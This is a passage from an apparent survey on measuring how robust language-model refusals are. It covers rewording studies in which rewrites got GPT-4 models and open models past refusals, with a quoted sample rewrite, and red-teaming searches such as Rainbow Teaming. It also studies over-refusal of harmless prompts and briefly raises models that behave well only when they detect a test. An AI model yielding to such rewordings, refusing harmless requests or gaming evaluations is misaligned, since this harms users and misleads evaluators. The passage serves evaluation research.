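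The limit concerns the true meaning of the prompts, so it applies to a safety detector only if every prompt that the detector labels harmful within the relevant distance is harmful. A detector that labels all text harmful has an unlimited radius, but that radius does not measure its quality. If a detector provably labels every prompt within K substitutions harmful, at least one of those labels is a false alarm.

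K − 1 limits how far a policy of refusing every nearby prompt can extend without blocking a legitimate request. It does not limit the radius of safe handling, because if an edit makes the request harmless, the model can answer it helpfully and the edited prompt still counts as handled safely.

### Variants of prompts that GPT-4 models refused

The most direct way to examine the prompts near a given one is to write variants of it and see whether the model still refuses. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* did this with 65 prompts that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused, including requests for ransomware messages and malicious code. Each prompt had 25 variants from five families: giving the model a role, changing the amount of detail requested, adding restrictions, making the request hypothetical, and asking for something more abstract. The researcher read each response and labelled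 it a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

The two models gave similar results. GPT-4o complied at least partly with 4.37% of its variants and GPT-4.1 with 5.28%, and these variants came from 27.7% and 31.8% of the original prompts, respectively. The type of item mattered more than the family of variant. GPT-4o complied at least partly with 16.0% of the variants that asked for ransomware text, and GPT-4.1 with 24.0%, but neither model complied even partly with any variant that asked for malware code.

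The study also summarises each neighbourhood by its entropy,

H = −Σ P_c log₂ P_c,

where P_c is the share of responses with label c. The entropy is zero if all 25 responses have the same label, about 0.24 if one differs, and 1.58 if the three labels are equally common. The median prompt had an entropy of zero for both models. Over all variants together, the figure was 0.293 for GPT-4o and 0.346 for GPT-4.1.

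All 71 variants that got past GPT-4o's refusal came from a minority of the original prompts, about four from each of 18 prompts. If every variant had had the same 4.37% chance of success, about 67% of the original prompts would have had at least one success among their 25 variants.

This concentration doesn't prove that wording was responsible. The study sampled one response per variant, and a prompt with a 16% chance of compliance in every wording would also give about four successes in 25 runs. The initial check that the model refused the prompt would exclude few such prompts, since the model would refuse them 84% of the time. Some variants also changed the request itself. A model that declines to write malicious code may reasonably explain in general terms how such code works, but the study could count that explanation as partial compliance.

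### Separating wording from chance

To see how often labels change by chance, an evaluator can repeat a prompt without altering it. Larsen's study of random seeds provides such a baseline. It measures the stability of a prompt over a model's 20 responses as

S = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / 20,

the share of responses with the most common label. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label over the 20 responses. At temperature 1 alone, with five responses per prompt, the lowest figure was 12.6%, for Gemma 3 12B, and the highest was the 23.6% already given for Llama 3.1 8B. Labelling noise alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature 0.

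Larsen's models are smaller than the GPT-4 models and the studies use different numbers of responses, so we cannot subtract one rate from the other. But labels change often enough without rewording that a single changed label after rewording is weak evidence of an effect. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, one response agreed with the label from repeated sampling only 90.3% of the time.

Repeated responses to every wording make it possible to separate the two sources of variation. Let q_i be the probability that the model complies with wording i, and record each response as 1 for compliance or 0 for refusal. For a wording drawn at random, the variance of one recorded response is

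Var(q_i) + mean of q_i(1 − q_i).

The first term is the effect of wording and the second is sampling noise. This decomposition is the law of total variance, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses to separate differences between questions from differences between responses to the same question.

Suppose a request has two wordings, and the model complies with one 10% of the time and the other 30%. The total variance is 0.16, with 0.01 from wording and 0.15 from random variation between responses (noise). An evaluator who samples one response per wording cannot distinguish this case from a model that complies with both 20% of the time. Averaging ten responses per wording reduces the noise variance in each average to 0.015, which is still larger than the 0.01 from wording. With 100 responses per wording it falls to 0.0015, and the difference becomes clear.

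*Brittlebench* (2026) splits accuracy results in a similar way, into parts for the question, the altered prompt and the individual run. It treats its reported prompt component as an upper bound on the effect of wording. Such a split also requires all the variants to measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states this as a formal assumption and keeps the task, answer format and scoring the same across variants. The GPT-4 variants that asked for more abstract answers would not meet that condition.

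Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym. They used signals inside a model to choose a word likely to trigger refusal, then sampled ten responses to each prompt. The replacement lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. As a control, they replaced a word that seemed unimportant to the refusal, and the rate changed by at most 2 points, with every confidence interval including zero.

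The researchers selected prompts that the model had refused, so some decline in refusals on a second test would be unsurprising. But that decline, like sampling noise, would also appear in the control. The larger drop after substituting the chosen synonym is therefore good evidence that wording affected the refusals. It also shows that the number of edits does little to predict how refusals change, since both groups of prompts had one word replaced.

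### Paraphrases of harmless requests

Harmless requests are useful for studying rewording because a consistent model should answer every version. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* builds ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 prompts, from 2,000 harmless seed prompts and five rewrites of each. Each rewrite had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to its seed, share no more than 90% of its characters by a standard overlap measure, and receive a middling score from three automatic harm classifiers. Each model ran at temperature 0, and a response counted as a refusal if it matched a list of refusal phrases.

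For every refused prompt r, the researchers find the five accepted prompts with the most similar sentence embeddings. They score each pair of an accepted prompt a and the refused prompt r as

C(a, r) = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast.

Drift is the average difference between the embeddings of matched tokens. Probability shift is the average difference in the probabilities the model gives those tokens. Perplexity contrast is the difference in how predictable the two prompts are to the model, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The confusion index of a refused prompt is the average score over its five pairs. For a whole model, the researchers report the mean of the index, its standard deviation (the confusion depth) and the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75 (the confusion rate).

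| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Mean confusion index | Confusion rate | Confusion depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.13% | 0.028 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% | 0.038 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% | 0.034 |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refuse almost the same share of harmless prompts, but their confusion rates differ by a factor of 100. Much of that difference comes from the threshold, and a slightly different threshold would give a very different ratio. The mean indices differ by only 0.067, or about two standard deviations, but the threshold of 0.75 is just above Mistral's mean and far above Qwen's.

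The scores also measure inconsistency only indirectly. A high score means the model processes the accepted and refused prompts differently, and the five nearest accepted prompts may not make the same request as the refused one. The minimum similarity for rewrites, 0.60, is also lenient, since it corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees between embeddings. Counting the groups of verified paraphrases that contain both accepted and refused prompts would be easier to interpret and would not need weights or a threshold.

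Rewording is only one influence on refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models on harmless classification tasks, using nine wordings of the instructions and 15 personas that the model had to adopt, such as a person of a particular religion or gender. This gives 135 combinations per text, so the researchers drew ten at random for each text and balanced them over the whole set. They could then estimate the average effect of each factor by testing less than a tenth of the combinations.

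The choice of model and task affected refusal rates more than the persona did. On the task of rating how offensive a text was, refusal rates ranged from 0% to 87.36% across models, with a mean of 14.68%. On a task about logical relations between sentences, the mean was 1.37%. Models also refused more often when the instructions left the answer format open.

One model's stability under a set of paraphrases gives little assurance that another model will be stable under the same set. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added an introduction claiming a legal role to each request, then paraphrased the introduction. With the lawyer's introduction, Llama refused 11 of 200 requests under one wording and 12 under the other, but the paraphrase raised Apertus's refusals from 34 to 57.

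### Rewrites that change the harm probability

Rewording harmful requests can have a much larger effect. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Gemma-4-31B complied with 28 times as many requests in their most indirect wording as in their bluntest.

Refusal labels are a coarse way to detect such changes, because a model can refuse two wordings almost every time and still have very different harm probabilities for them. Angell and colleagues therefore estimated p(x) for each rewrite by importance sampling. They used another model, Grok-3, to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each StrongREJECT request, without trying to design an attack. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests about biological hazards, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewrites.

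For some requests, such as one for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, p(x) shifted by several orders of magnitude. The table gives the estimated harm probability for that request and for the most harmful of its 25 rewrites.

| Model | Original | Most harmful rewrite | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | About 200,000 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 | About 2 million times |
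| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 | About 2,250 times |

For Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, the most harmful rewrite was "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" It asks for the same thing as the original, but its word-level edit distance from the original is nine, equal to the original's length in words, so a test of one-word or two-word changes would miss it. With a harm limit of one in a million, this estimate puts the original prompt just inside Phi-4's safe region and the rewrite far outside.

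Choosing the rewrite with the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect, because that estimate is likely to be too high by chance. To check for this, the researchers sampled directly from the tested models, drawing 100 responses to the original and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate for each of 100 of the requests. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, increases too large for sampling noise to plausibly explain.

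Changes in meaning may explain part of the increases in harm probability after rewording. Angell and colleagues describe the rewrites as generally equivalent to the originals, but some of their examples leave out part of the request. One original asks how to starve a dog without raising alarm and how to make it look as if the dog is eating normally, and the rewrite drops the second question. In another, the user says outright that a credit card dispute is a trick to get money back, but the rewrite omits the trick and asks for help to proceed legally. A higher harm probability for such a rewrite partly reflects a different request, so an evaluator should check whether the worst rewrites keep the original meaning before attributing the increase to wording.

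### What 25 rewrites without a failure can prove

Suppose an evaluator draws 25 rewrites of a request independently from a fixed generator, tests each one thoroughly, and finds that none changes the verdict from safe to unsafe. The zero-failure formula for responses to a single prompt also gives an upper limit on s, the share of the generator's rewrites that would change the verdict. With the whole 5% error probability on the upper side, the limit is

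s = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11.3%.

At 95% confidence, as many as one rewrite in nine could still be unsafe. The two-sided interval used for single prompts would put the upper limit at 13.7%. To bring the limit below 1%, the evaluator would need 299 rewrites without a failure.

Thorough testing means sampling each rewrite often enough to decide whether its harm probability exceeds ε. With only one response per rewrite, the 11.3% is an upper bound on the average harm probability, not on the share of unsafe rewrites. If every rewrite had a harm probability of 5%, all of them would be outside the region for ε = 1%, but the evaluator would still see 25 harmless responses about 28% of the time.

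The calculation also needs independent draws. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3 for all 25 paraphrases in one list, so each could depend on those before it. The list may be more varied than independent draws if the model avoids repeating itself, or less varied if it settles into a pattern. The GPT-4 variants came from five chosen families, so the 47 GPT-4o prompts with no success in 25 attempts do not support an 11.3% limit either.

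Even with independent draws, the limit applies only to rewrites from that generator. If the generator produces only polite, grammatical English, the limit doesn't cover misspelled requests or requests in another language.

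## Estimating the safe share of a prompt distribution, including rare failures

A test of 25 rewrites supports a claim about one generator's rewrites of one request. The same reasoning supports claims about a much wider set of prompts if the evaluator can state a rule for drawing from it. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, call such a claim a probabilistic specification, which consists of a prompt distribution, a property that the response should have, and a probability. For example, a specification might state that the response to a random harm-seeking prompt is safe with probability at least 0.99. The evaluator draws n independent prompts, counts the failures and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval from the count.

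The upper limit on the failure rate does not depend on the number of possible prompts. If 3,000 sampled prompts produce no failures, the limit is about 0.1%, whether the generator can produce a million prompts or 10⁹⁴. But the prompt space is so large that any distribution an evaluator can draw from gives nearly all possible texts a probability of zero or almost zero, so failures among those texts barely affect the estimate.

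### Average harm and the safe share

Most evaluators sample one response per prompt. The fraction of harmful responses then estimates the average of p(x) over the distribution, which can be very different from the share of prompts outside the safe region. Suppose every prompt in one distribution has a 1% probability of producing harm, while in another, 1% of prompts always produce harm and the rest never do. Both give about ten harmful responses in a thousand. If the limit on each prompt's harm probability is 0.1%, the safe share is zero in the first distribution and 99% in the second.

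The average does limit the unsafe share. By Markov's inequality,

Pr[p(x) > ε] ≤ (average of p(x)) / ε.

If the average is at most 0.1% and ε is 1%, at most 10% of prompts are outside the region. If ε is one in a million, the same average gives a limit above 100%, so it doesn't restrict how many prompts could be outside the region.

To estimate the safe share directly, an evaluator has to decide whether each sampled prompt is inside the region. *BEAVER* does this with the program's bounds, using the same 300 prompts per task and ε of 10% as in its tests of single prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in its email task are outside the region for each of the five models. On toxic text, the corresponding lower limits are 83% to 90% for three models, but 14% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The prompts were written to provoke failures, so these shares do not apply to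 ordinary traffic.

For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, BEAVER found 142 prompts inside the region and 54 outside, and left 104 undecided. These counts imply that at least about 42% of the distribution is inside the region and at least 14% is outside, so the safe share is between about 42% and 86%. Most of that gap comes from the undecided prompts.

### Writing the distribution as a program

Lumos is a programming language for probabilistic specifications. A Lumos program describes how to build and judge one random test. The software runs the program n times and computes the interval.

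Chaudhary and colleagues' first example is a three-turn conversation, based on a specification that Wang and colleagues published in 2025. The evaluator supplies a graph whose nodes are harm-seeking questions and whose edges join questions with similar meanings. The program draws a first question, then one of its neighbours, then an unused neighbour of the second question. It puts the questions to the model in turn, including the conversation so far in each prompt. The run counts as safe only if a judge labels all three responses safe.

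With 2,000 questions and ten neighbours each, there are 2,000 × 10 × 9 = 180,000 such sequences. The number of possible prompts is far larger, because later prompts contain the model's own responses. A thousand runs would cover less than 1% of the sequences and still give a valid interval for the whole distribution. That distribution depends on the graph, because a question with few neighbours seldom comes up in the second or third turn. A failure that depends on asking such a question late therefore has little weight.

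An adaptive version chooses the next question based on the model's last response. Each question has a score for its similarity to a harmful goal. If the model refuses, the program moves to a neighbouring question that is less similar to the goal, and if the model complies, the program moves to one that is more similar. The turns within a run depend on each other, but the runs are still independent, so the same interval applies.

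For the interval to hold, the judge and any other tools must not carry information from one run to the next, for example by caching responses, and must treat the same input the same way throughout. The second condition is easy to break by accident. If a company updates a hosted model halfway through the test, the early and late runs come from different distributions.

The longest set of results in *Lumos* concerns models that read images. The program draws a simulated driving scene, asks a yes-or-no question about it and compares the response with the known answer. Each range below is a 95% confidence interval for the share of correct responses, based on 200 scenes.

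| Question and weather | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? Clear | 0.89–0.96 | 0.78–0.88 |
| Is a right turn possible? Heavy rain | 0.50–0.62 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Must the vehicle stop? Clear | 0.19–0.30 | 0.49–0.61 |
| Must the vehicle stop? Heavy rain | 0.58–0.71 | 0.79–0.90 |

A right turn is always possible in the rainy right-turn scenes, so every error Qwen2-VL makes there is a refusal to turn when the road is clear. Chaudhary and colleagues describe this result as a critical safety failure, but the stopping question can reveal more dangerous errors. In one case, LLaVA reported a clear road when a barrier was directly ahead. The table is better evidence of how narrowly each interval applies, because changing only the weather moved each of these intervals so far that it no longer overlapped with the original.

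A second test measured how often models leak email addresses. The program took ten prompts from a public archive of company emails and put a random mixture of attack instructions in front of each. For each of 50 mixtures per prompt, BEAVER bounded the probability that the model would not leak an address. The program then averaged these bounds and added a margin for sampling error, which gave a 95% confidence interval for each prompt. Across the ten prompts, the lower and upper limits averaged 0.39 and 0.90 for Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.52 and 0.76 for Qwen3 4B. The researchers conclude that Qwen3 4B leaks an address with a probability of at least 24%. However, the 95% confidence applies to each prompt's interval, and not necessarily to the average of the ten.

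When the researchers instead sampled one response per prompt, the interval was 0.94 to 0.99 for both models, which appears to contradict the lower figures. They explain that these samples reflect the models' default sampling settings, while BEAVER covers everything the model could generate. The more favourable interval may be the relevant one for a service that runs on the default settings, so a specification is incomplete without the sampling settings.

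### Bounds on the worst conversation

Lumos averages over the conversations its program draws. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) instead look for a lower bound that holds for any user who makes only small edits to a reference message, including one who adapts to the model's responses. Let q be the lowest probability, over all safe states of the conversation and all permitted messages, that the next turn is also safe. The probability of k safe turns is then at least q^k.

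This bound falls quickly. With q = 0.95, it is 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. A 90% guarantee over 20 turns requires q to be about 0.995. Liu, Chong and colleagues prove that the bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because a system whose turns are each independently safe with probability q meets it exactly.

They propose two assumptions meant to improve the bound. The first concerns a conversation's margin, which is its distance from the nearest unsafe state in an embedding space. It assumes that, with probability at least β, each turn stays safe and keeps a fixed fraction of this margin. The bound becomes β^k, which is better if β exceeds q. But staying safe is part of the event that defines β, so the true β cannot exceed the true q. An apparent gain can arise only when the estimate of β is less cautious than the estimate of q.

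The second assumption, which divides conversations into clusters, has the same difficulty. In one example, a turn stays safe and within its cluster with probability at least 0.98, a move between clusters is safe with probability 0.7, and q is 0.9. For twenty turns with three moves, the cluster bound is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ = 0.24, twice the simple bound of 0.9²⁰ = 0.12. But if every safe state belongs to a cluster with the 0.98 guarantee, q must be at least 0.98, which raises the simple bound to 0.98²⁰ = 0.67, higher than the cluster bound.

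The experiments used six models and edits of up to five characters. The researchers estimated β by sampling, which can miss a worse state. The models stayed safe 19 to 30 percentage points more often than the bound required, even against users who steered the conversation gradually towards harm, whom the guarantee does not cover. However, staying safe under one kind of attack is weak evidence for a claim about the worst kind.

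### Failures too rare to sample

If one prompt in a million fails, an evaluator needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared ways of estimating such rates from far fewer prompts. They tested small models with one, two or four layers on eight prompt distributions, including random English words and random fragments of Python code. Each distribution drew the token at every position independently. A "failure" meant that the model ranked a chosen token as the most likely next token.

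In this simplified setting, the researchers could measure the true rates by running 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts for each model and distribution. They chose target tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, then allowed each method about 65,536 runs of the model. The measured rates are rough at the low end, since a rate of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to only about four occurrences in 4.3 billion prompts.

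Two of the methods use importance sampling, this time over prompts instead of responses. They sample prompts from a distribution Q that favours failures, then weight each failing prompt x by D(x)/Q(x), where D is the original prompt distribution.

Suppose a model fails only when two particular tokens appear at two particular positions, each with probability 1/1,000 under D, so the failure rate is one in a million. If Q raises each probability to 1/2, the model fails on a quarter of the sampled prompts, and each failure has weight (0.001/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is a quarter of that weight, or 10⁻⁶.

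A good Q is hard to find because text cannot be changed in small steps towards a failure. Wu and Hilton use gradients, which predict how the model's score for the target would change if tokens could be blended continuously, and so only approximate the effect of swapping one token for another. Their first method uses these predictions to raise or lower the probability of each token separately at every position, so it cannot represent a failure that depends on a combination, such as two matching tokens. Their second method takes a random walk through complete prompts, proposing one replacement at a time and favouring prompts with a high score for the target. It can find combinations, but successive prompts are not independent.

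The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, do not require finding a failure. They run the model on ordinary prompts, record its internal activations or output scores, and extrapolate beyond the observed values. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other splits the model's final internal vector into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the a from any prompt with the b from any other, so 65,536 prompts yield 4.3 billion artificial vectors.

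If a failure requires an unusual a and an unusual b, each with a chance of one in 10,000, its rate is 10⁻⁸. A sample of 65,536 prompts would almost certainly contain no failure, but it would contain six or seven unusual values of each part. Pairing every sampled a with every sampled b gives 4.3 billion pairs, including about 43 failures, which is the correct rate if the parts are independent.

The researchers scored an estimate q of a true rate p by the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero when the estimate is exact. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the loss penalises falsely reassuring underestimates more heavily. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

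| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling scored best at every model size. The version that adjusts tokens separately worked best on the one-layer model, and the random-walk version worked best on the two larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. All the scores somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy, because the researchers first rescaled each method's estimates using the known rates of other target tokens, which an evaluator facing an unknown rate could not do.

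Wu and Hilton nevertheless want better forms of extrapolation, because importance sampling works only if it can find failures. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose outputs look random and are practically impossible to trace back to an input. Nobody could find a prompt that gives a chosen output, but we can estimate the probability of that output by treating the outputs as random. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test might pose a similar problem if the prompts that reveal its other behaviour are too hard to find.

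Their other reason is that a developer could train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this amounts to training on the failures found, which developers already do. Extrapolation could reduce failures that no search has found, but the current version is not accurate enough. When the researchers gave the recombination method many more samples, it improved and then levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling, which suggests that its independence assumption is false. The setting also differs greatly from a chatbot's harmful response, which is many tokens long and follows a prompt whose words depend on one another.

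### Forecasting the worst prompt from the best-known ones

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from harm probabilities instead of internal activations. They measure p(x), the probability that prompt x produces a harmful output, for a few hundred prompts. They then use the highest values to predict the largest p(x) among many more prompts, even if none of the measured prompts has produced a visible failure.

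Their method first converts each harm probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which increases with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, shows that the largest of many independent values tends under fairly general conditions to follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that ψ belongs to the Gumbel type. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance of exceeding a high score ψ is

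S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ−μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ−μ)/β),

because 1 − e^(−z) is close to z when z is small. Taking logarithms gives a straight line,

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a = −1/β and b = μ/β.

Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = a·Q(n) + b, and

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper prints log n − b in this last step, which does not follow from the previous line. Since a is negative, the corrected score rises in proportion to log n. Undoing the conversion gives −log p = C·n^(−β), where C is a constant. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor.

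Suppose the prompt at the top 1-in-100 level has a harm probability of 10⁻⁶, and the one at the 1-in-1,000 level has 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p falls by one third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes it falls by another third at each further tenfold step.

| Level | −log₁₀ p | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 10⁻⁴ (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
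| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

With the printed sign, the forecast at 1 in 100,000 would be 99.6% instead of 1.7%. The accuracy Jones and colleagues report suggests that the sign error is only in the text.

The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the measured value at the 1-in-1,000 level were about three times lower, at 10⁻⁴·⁵, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would be 0.3%, and if it were about three times higher, the forecast would be 6.4%. In practice, the researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set, so one unusual prompt can change the forecast considerably.

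They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest harm probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of the probability of any harmful response. They compared the forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the ψ scores and so uses typical prompts to predict extreme ones.

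| Measure | Gumbel-tail forecast | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the highest harm probability, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts below the true value | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in the share of prompts above a threshold, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, and an evaluator would not know in advance which forecasts those were.

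If the threshold is set to ε, the share of prompts above it is the unsafe share, so this quantity is more relevant to the safe region. Gumbel-tail forecasts of it were typically wrong by a factor of about six, and the baseline forecasts by a factor of several thousand. The thresholds ranged from 10% to 90%, far too high for a busy service to use as ε. The forecasts also used the probability of a single key word in the harmful sentence, which is higher than the probability of the whole sentence.

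Jones and colleagues regard an underestimate as the more dangerous error, and they note that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time. A forecast that got the 1-in-n value, Q(n), exactly right would still underestimate the highest value among n random prompts about 63% of the time. The observed rate of 34% suggests that the method tends to overestimate Q(n), which is the safer direction.

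A smaller test used actual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing a key word. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. The range was narrower because many of these prompts already had measurable harm probabilities.

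No test extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Going from a thousand prompts to a billion would require a factor of a million, and the trend could stop being linear over that range. A forecast would also miss an isolated group of failures. For example, if one prompt in ten million contained a phrase that always disabled the model's refusals, the ten highest scores among a thousand ordinary prompts would not reveal it.

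### Predicting the risk of unseen rewrites

Angell and colleagues make a more modest prediction without assuming a shape for the tail. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts in the distribution whose harm probability is at most τ. If n new prompts are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

If 1% of prompts exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does so is 63%. The researchers replaced F with the share observed in an evaluation set, using their importance-sampling estimates for p(x). Of the 7,725 rewrites of harmful requests described earlier, they randomly assigned 30% to the evaluation set and held back the rest as unseen prompts. The predicted risks closely matched the observed ones.

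However, the researchers split individual rewrites at random, so all 309 requests almost certainly had rewrites in both sets. The chance that none of a request's 25 rewrites landed in the evaluation set was about 0.7²⁵, or one in 7,500. The result therefore shows that harm estimates for some wordings predict the risk from other wordings of the same requests. To test prediction for new requests, the researchers would have had to keep all 25 rewrites of each request in the same set.

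The observed share is also uninformative when τ is above the highest value in the evaluation set, because it is then zero and predicts no risk. Even if none of about 2,300 prompts has a value above τ, the true share could still be 0.13% at 95% confidence. At that share, the roughly 5,400 unseen prompts would almost certainly include at least one above τ. Jones and colleagues use a straight line to estimate the share beyond the highest observed value, which requires an assumption about the tail.

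### When users send different prompts

All these estimates assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and leave changes in the distribution to later work. They suggest drawing evaluation prompts from past traffic or a small trial release, but acknowledge that traffic changes over time and that attackers adapt to the model.

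If no prompt is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the unsafe share in use is at most c times the unsafe share in the test. For example, if a service's proportion of medical questions doubles and the mix within each topic stays the same, its unsafe share can at most double.

An adaptive user can make c very large. Suppose one prompt in a million is unsafe under the test distribution. If a million users each send one prompt drawn independently from that distribution, they will send about one unsafe prompt in total. But a user who finds an unsafe prompt can send it every time, making that user's unsafe share 100%. Even if only one prompt in 10,000 comes from such users, the unsafe share of all traffic rises from one in a million to about 100 in a million. An accurate estimate for the original distribution would not reflect this increase, because that distribution does not represent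 these users' prompts.

Finding an unsafe prompt need not take much skill. If 1% of a generator's rewrites are unsafe, a user who draws 25 at random has a 22% chance of finding at least one. Users who learn from each response can do better, since they aren't limited to that generator's rewrites.

A long conversation can also move prompts away from the tested distribution, because each prompt includes the earlier turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the open models gave safe responses 85% to 100% of the time on the first turn, in line with the usual single-turn benchmarks. Those rates did not reliably predict how the models behaved later in long conversations.

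An evaluator can include adaptation in the specification, as the adaptive Lumos program does. The interval then covers one fixed strategy for choosing the next question, so a user who chooses questions differently is still outside the distribution.

Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives every possible prompt some probability, and estimating extremely small failure rates on it. This is very demanding because there are so many possible texts. If the distribution is uniform over endings of 20 tokens, each ending has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, so an evaluator could rule out a single unsafe ending only by showing that the failure rate was below that. The lowest rates in Wu and Hilton's experiments were around 10⁻⁹.

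## Mapping safe and unsafe prompts by their features

Researchers group prompts by features such as topic or tone and look for failures in each group, because a failure rate for a whole prompt distribution does not show which kinds of prompt make the model fail.

### How quality-diversity search works

A search for a single worst prompt tends to return many variants of one failure. Quality-diversity search instead collects the worst failure of each kind. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. Applied to prompts, it works as follows:

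1. The researcher chooses some features and divides each into categories or intervals. Each combination is a cell.
2. The program tests some initial prompts, scores how harmful the responses are, and puts each prompt in its cell.
3. It picks a stored prompt at random, changes it (by paraphrasing it, for example) and tests the result.
4. If the new prompt's cell is empty, or the new prompt scores higher than the one stored there, the program stores the new prompt.
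5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the features are language (English or French) and tone (blunt or polite). The worst prompt so far is in polite English and scores 0.6. The program translates it into polite French, which scores only 0.3. A search for only the worst prompt might discard the translation, but MAP-Elites stores it because the cell for polite French prompts is empty. Changing the stored translation later might produce a blunt French prompt that scores 0.9.

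*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first prominent use of this method on language models. Its grid has ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack. The program chooses a target cell, and a language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit it. Choosing the cell first avoids having to classify the new prompt, but the prompt may not have the features of its cell. A judge model then compares the responses to the new and stored prompts, and the program keeps the prompt with the more unsafe response.

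After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, according to GPT-4. The figure was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The program did worse when it ignored stored prompts or varied each prompt only within its own cell, so failures of one kind helped it find others. These percentages do not estimate how often the models respond unsafely to ordinary prompts, because the program tried about 20 prompts per cell and kept the one that drew the most unsafe response.

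### Maps of three models

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) maps prompts by two numerical features. Indirectness runs from 0 for a plain request to 1 for a highly metaphorical or hypothetical one. Claimed authority runs from 0 for none to 1 for an administrator or expert. Dividing each feature into 25 intervals gives a grid of 625 cells. GPT-5-Mini read each prompt and assigned both values.

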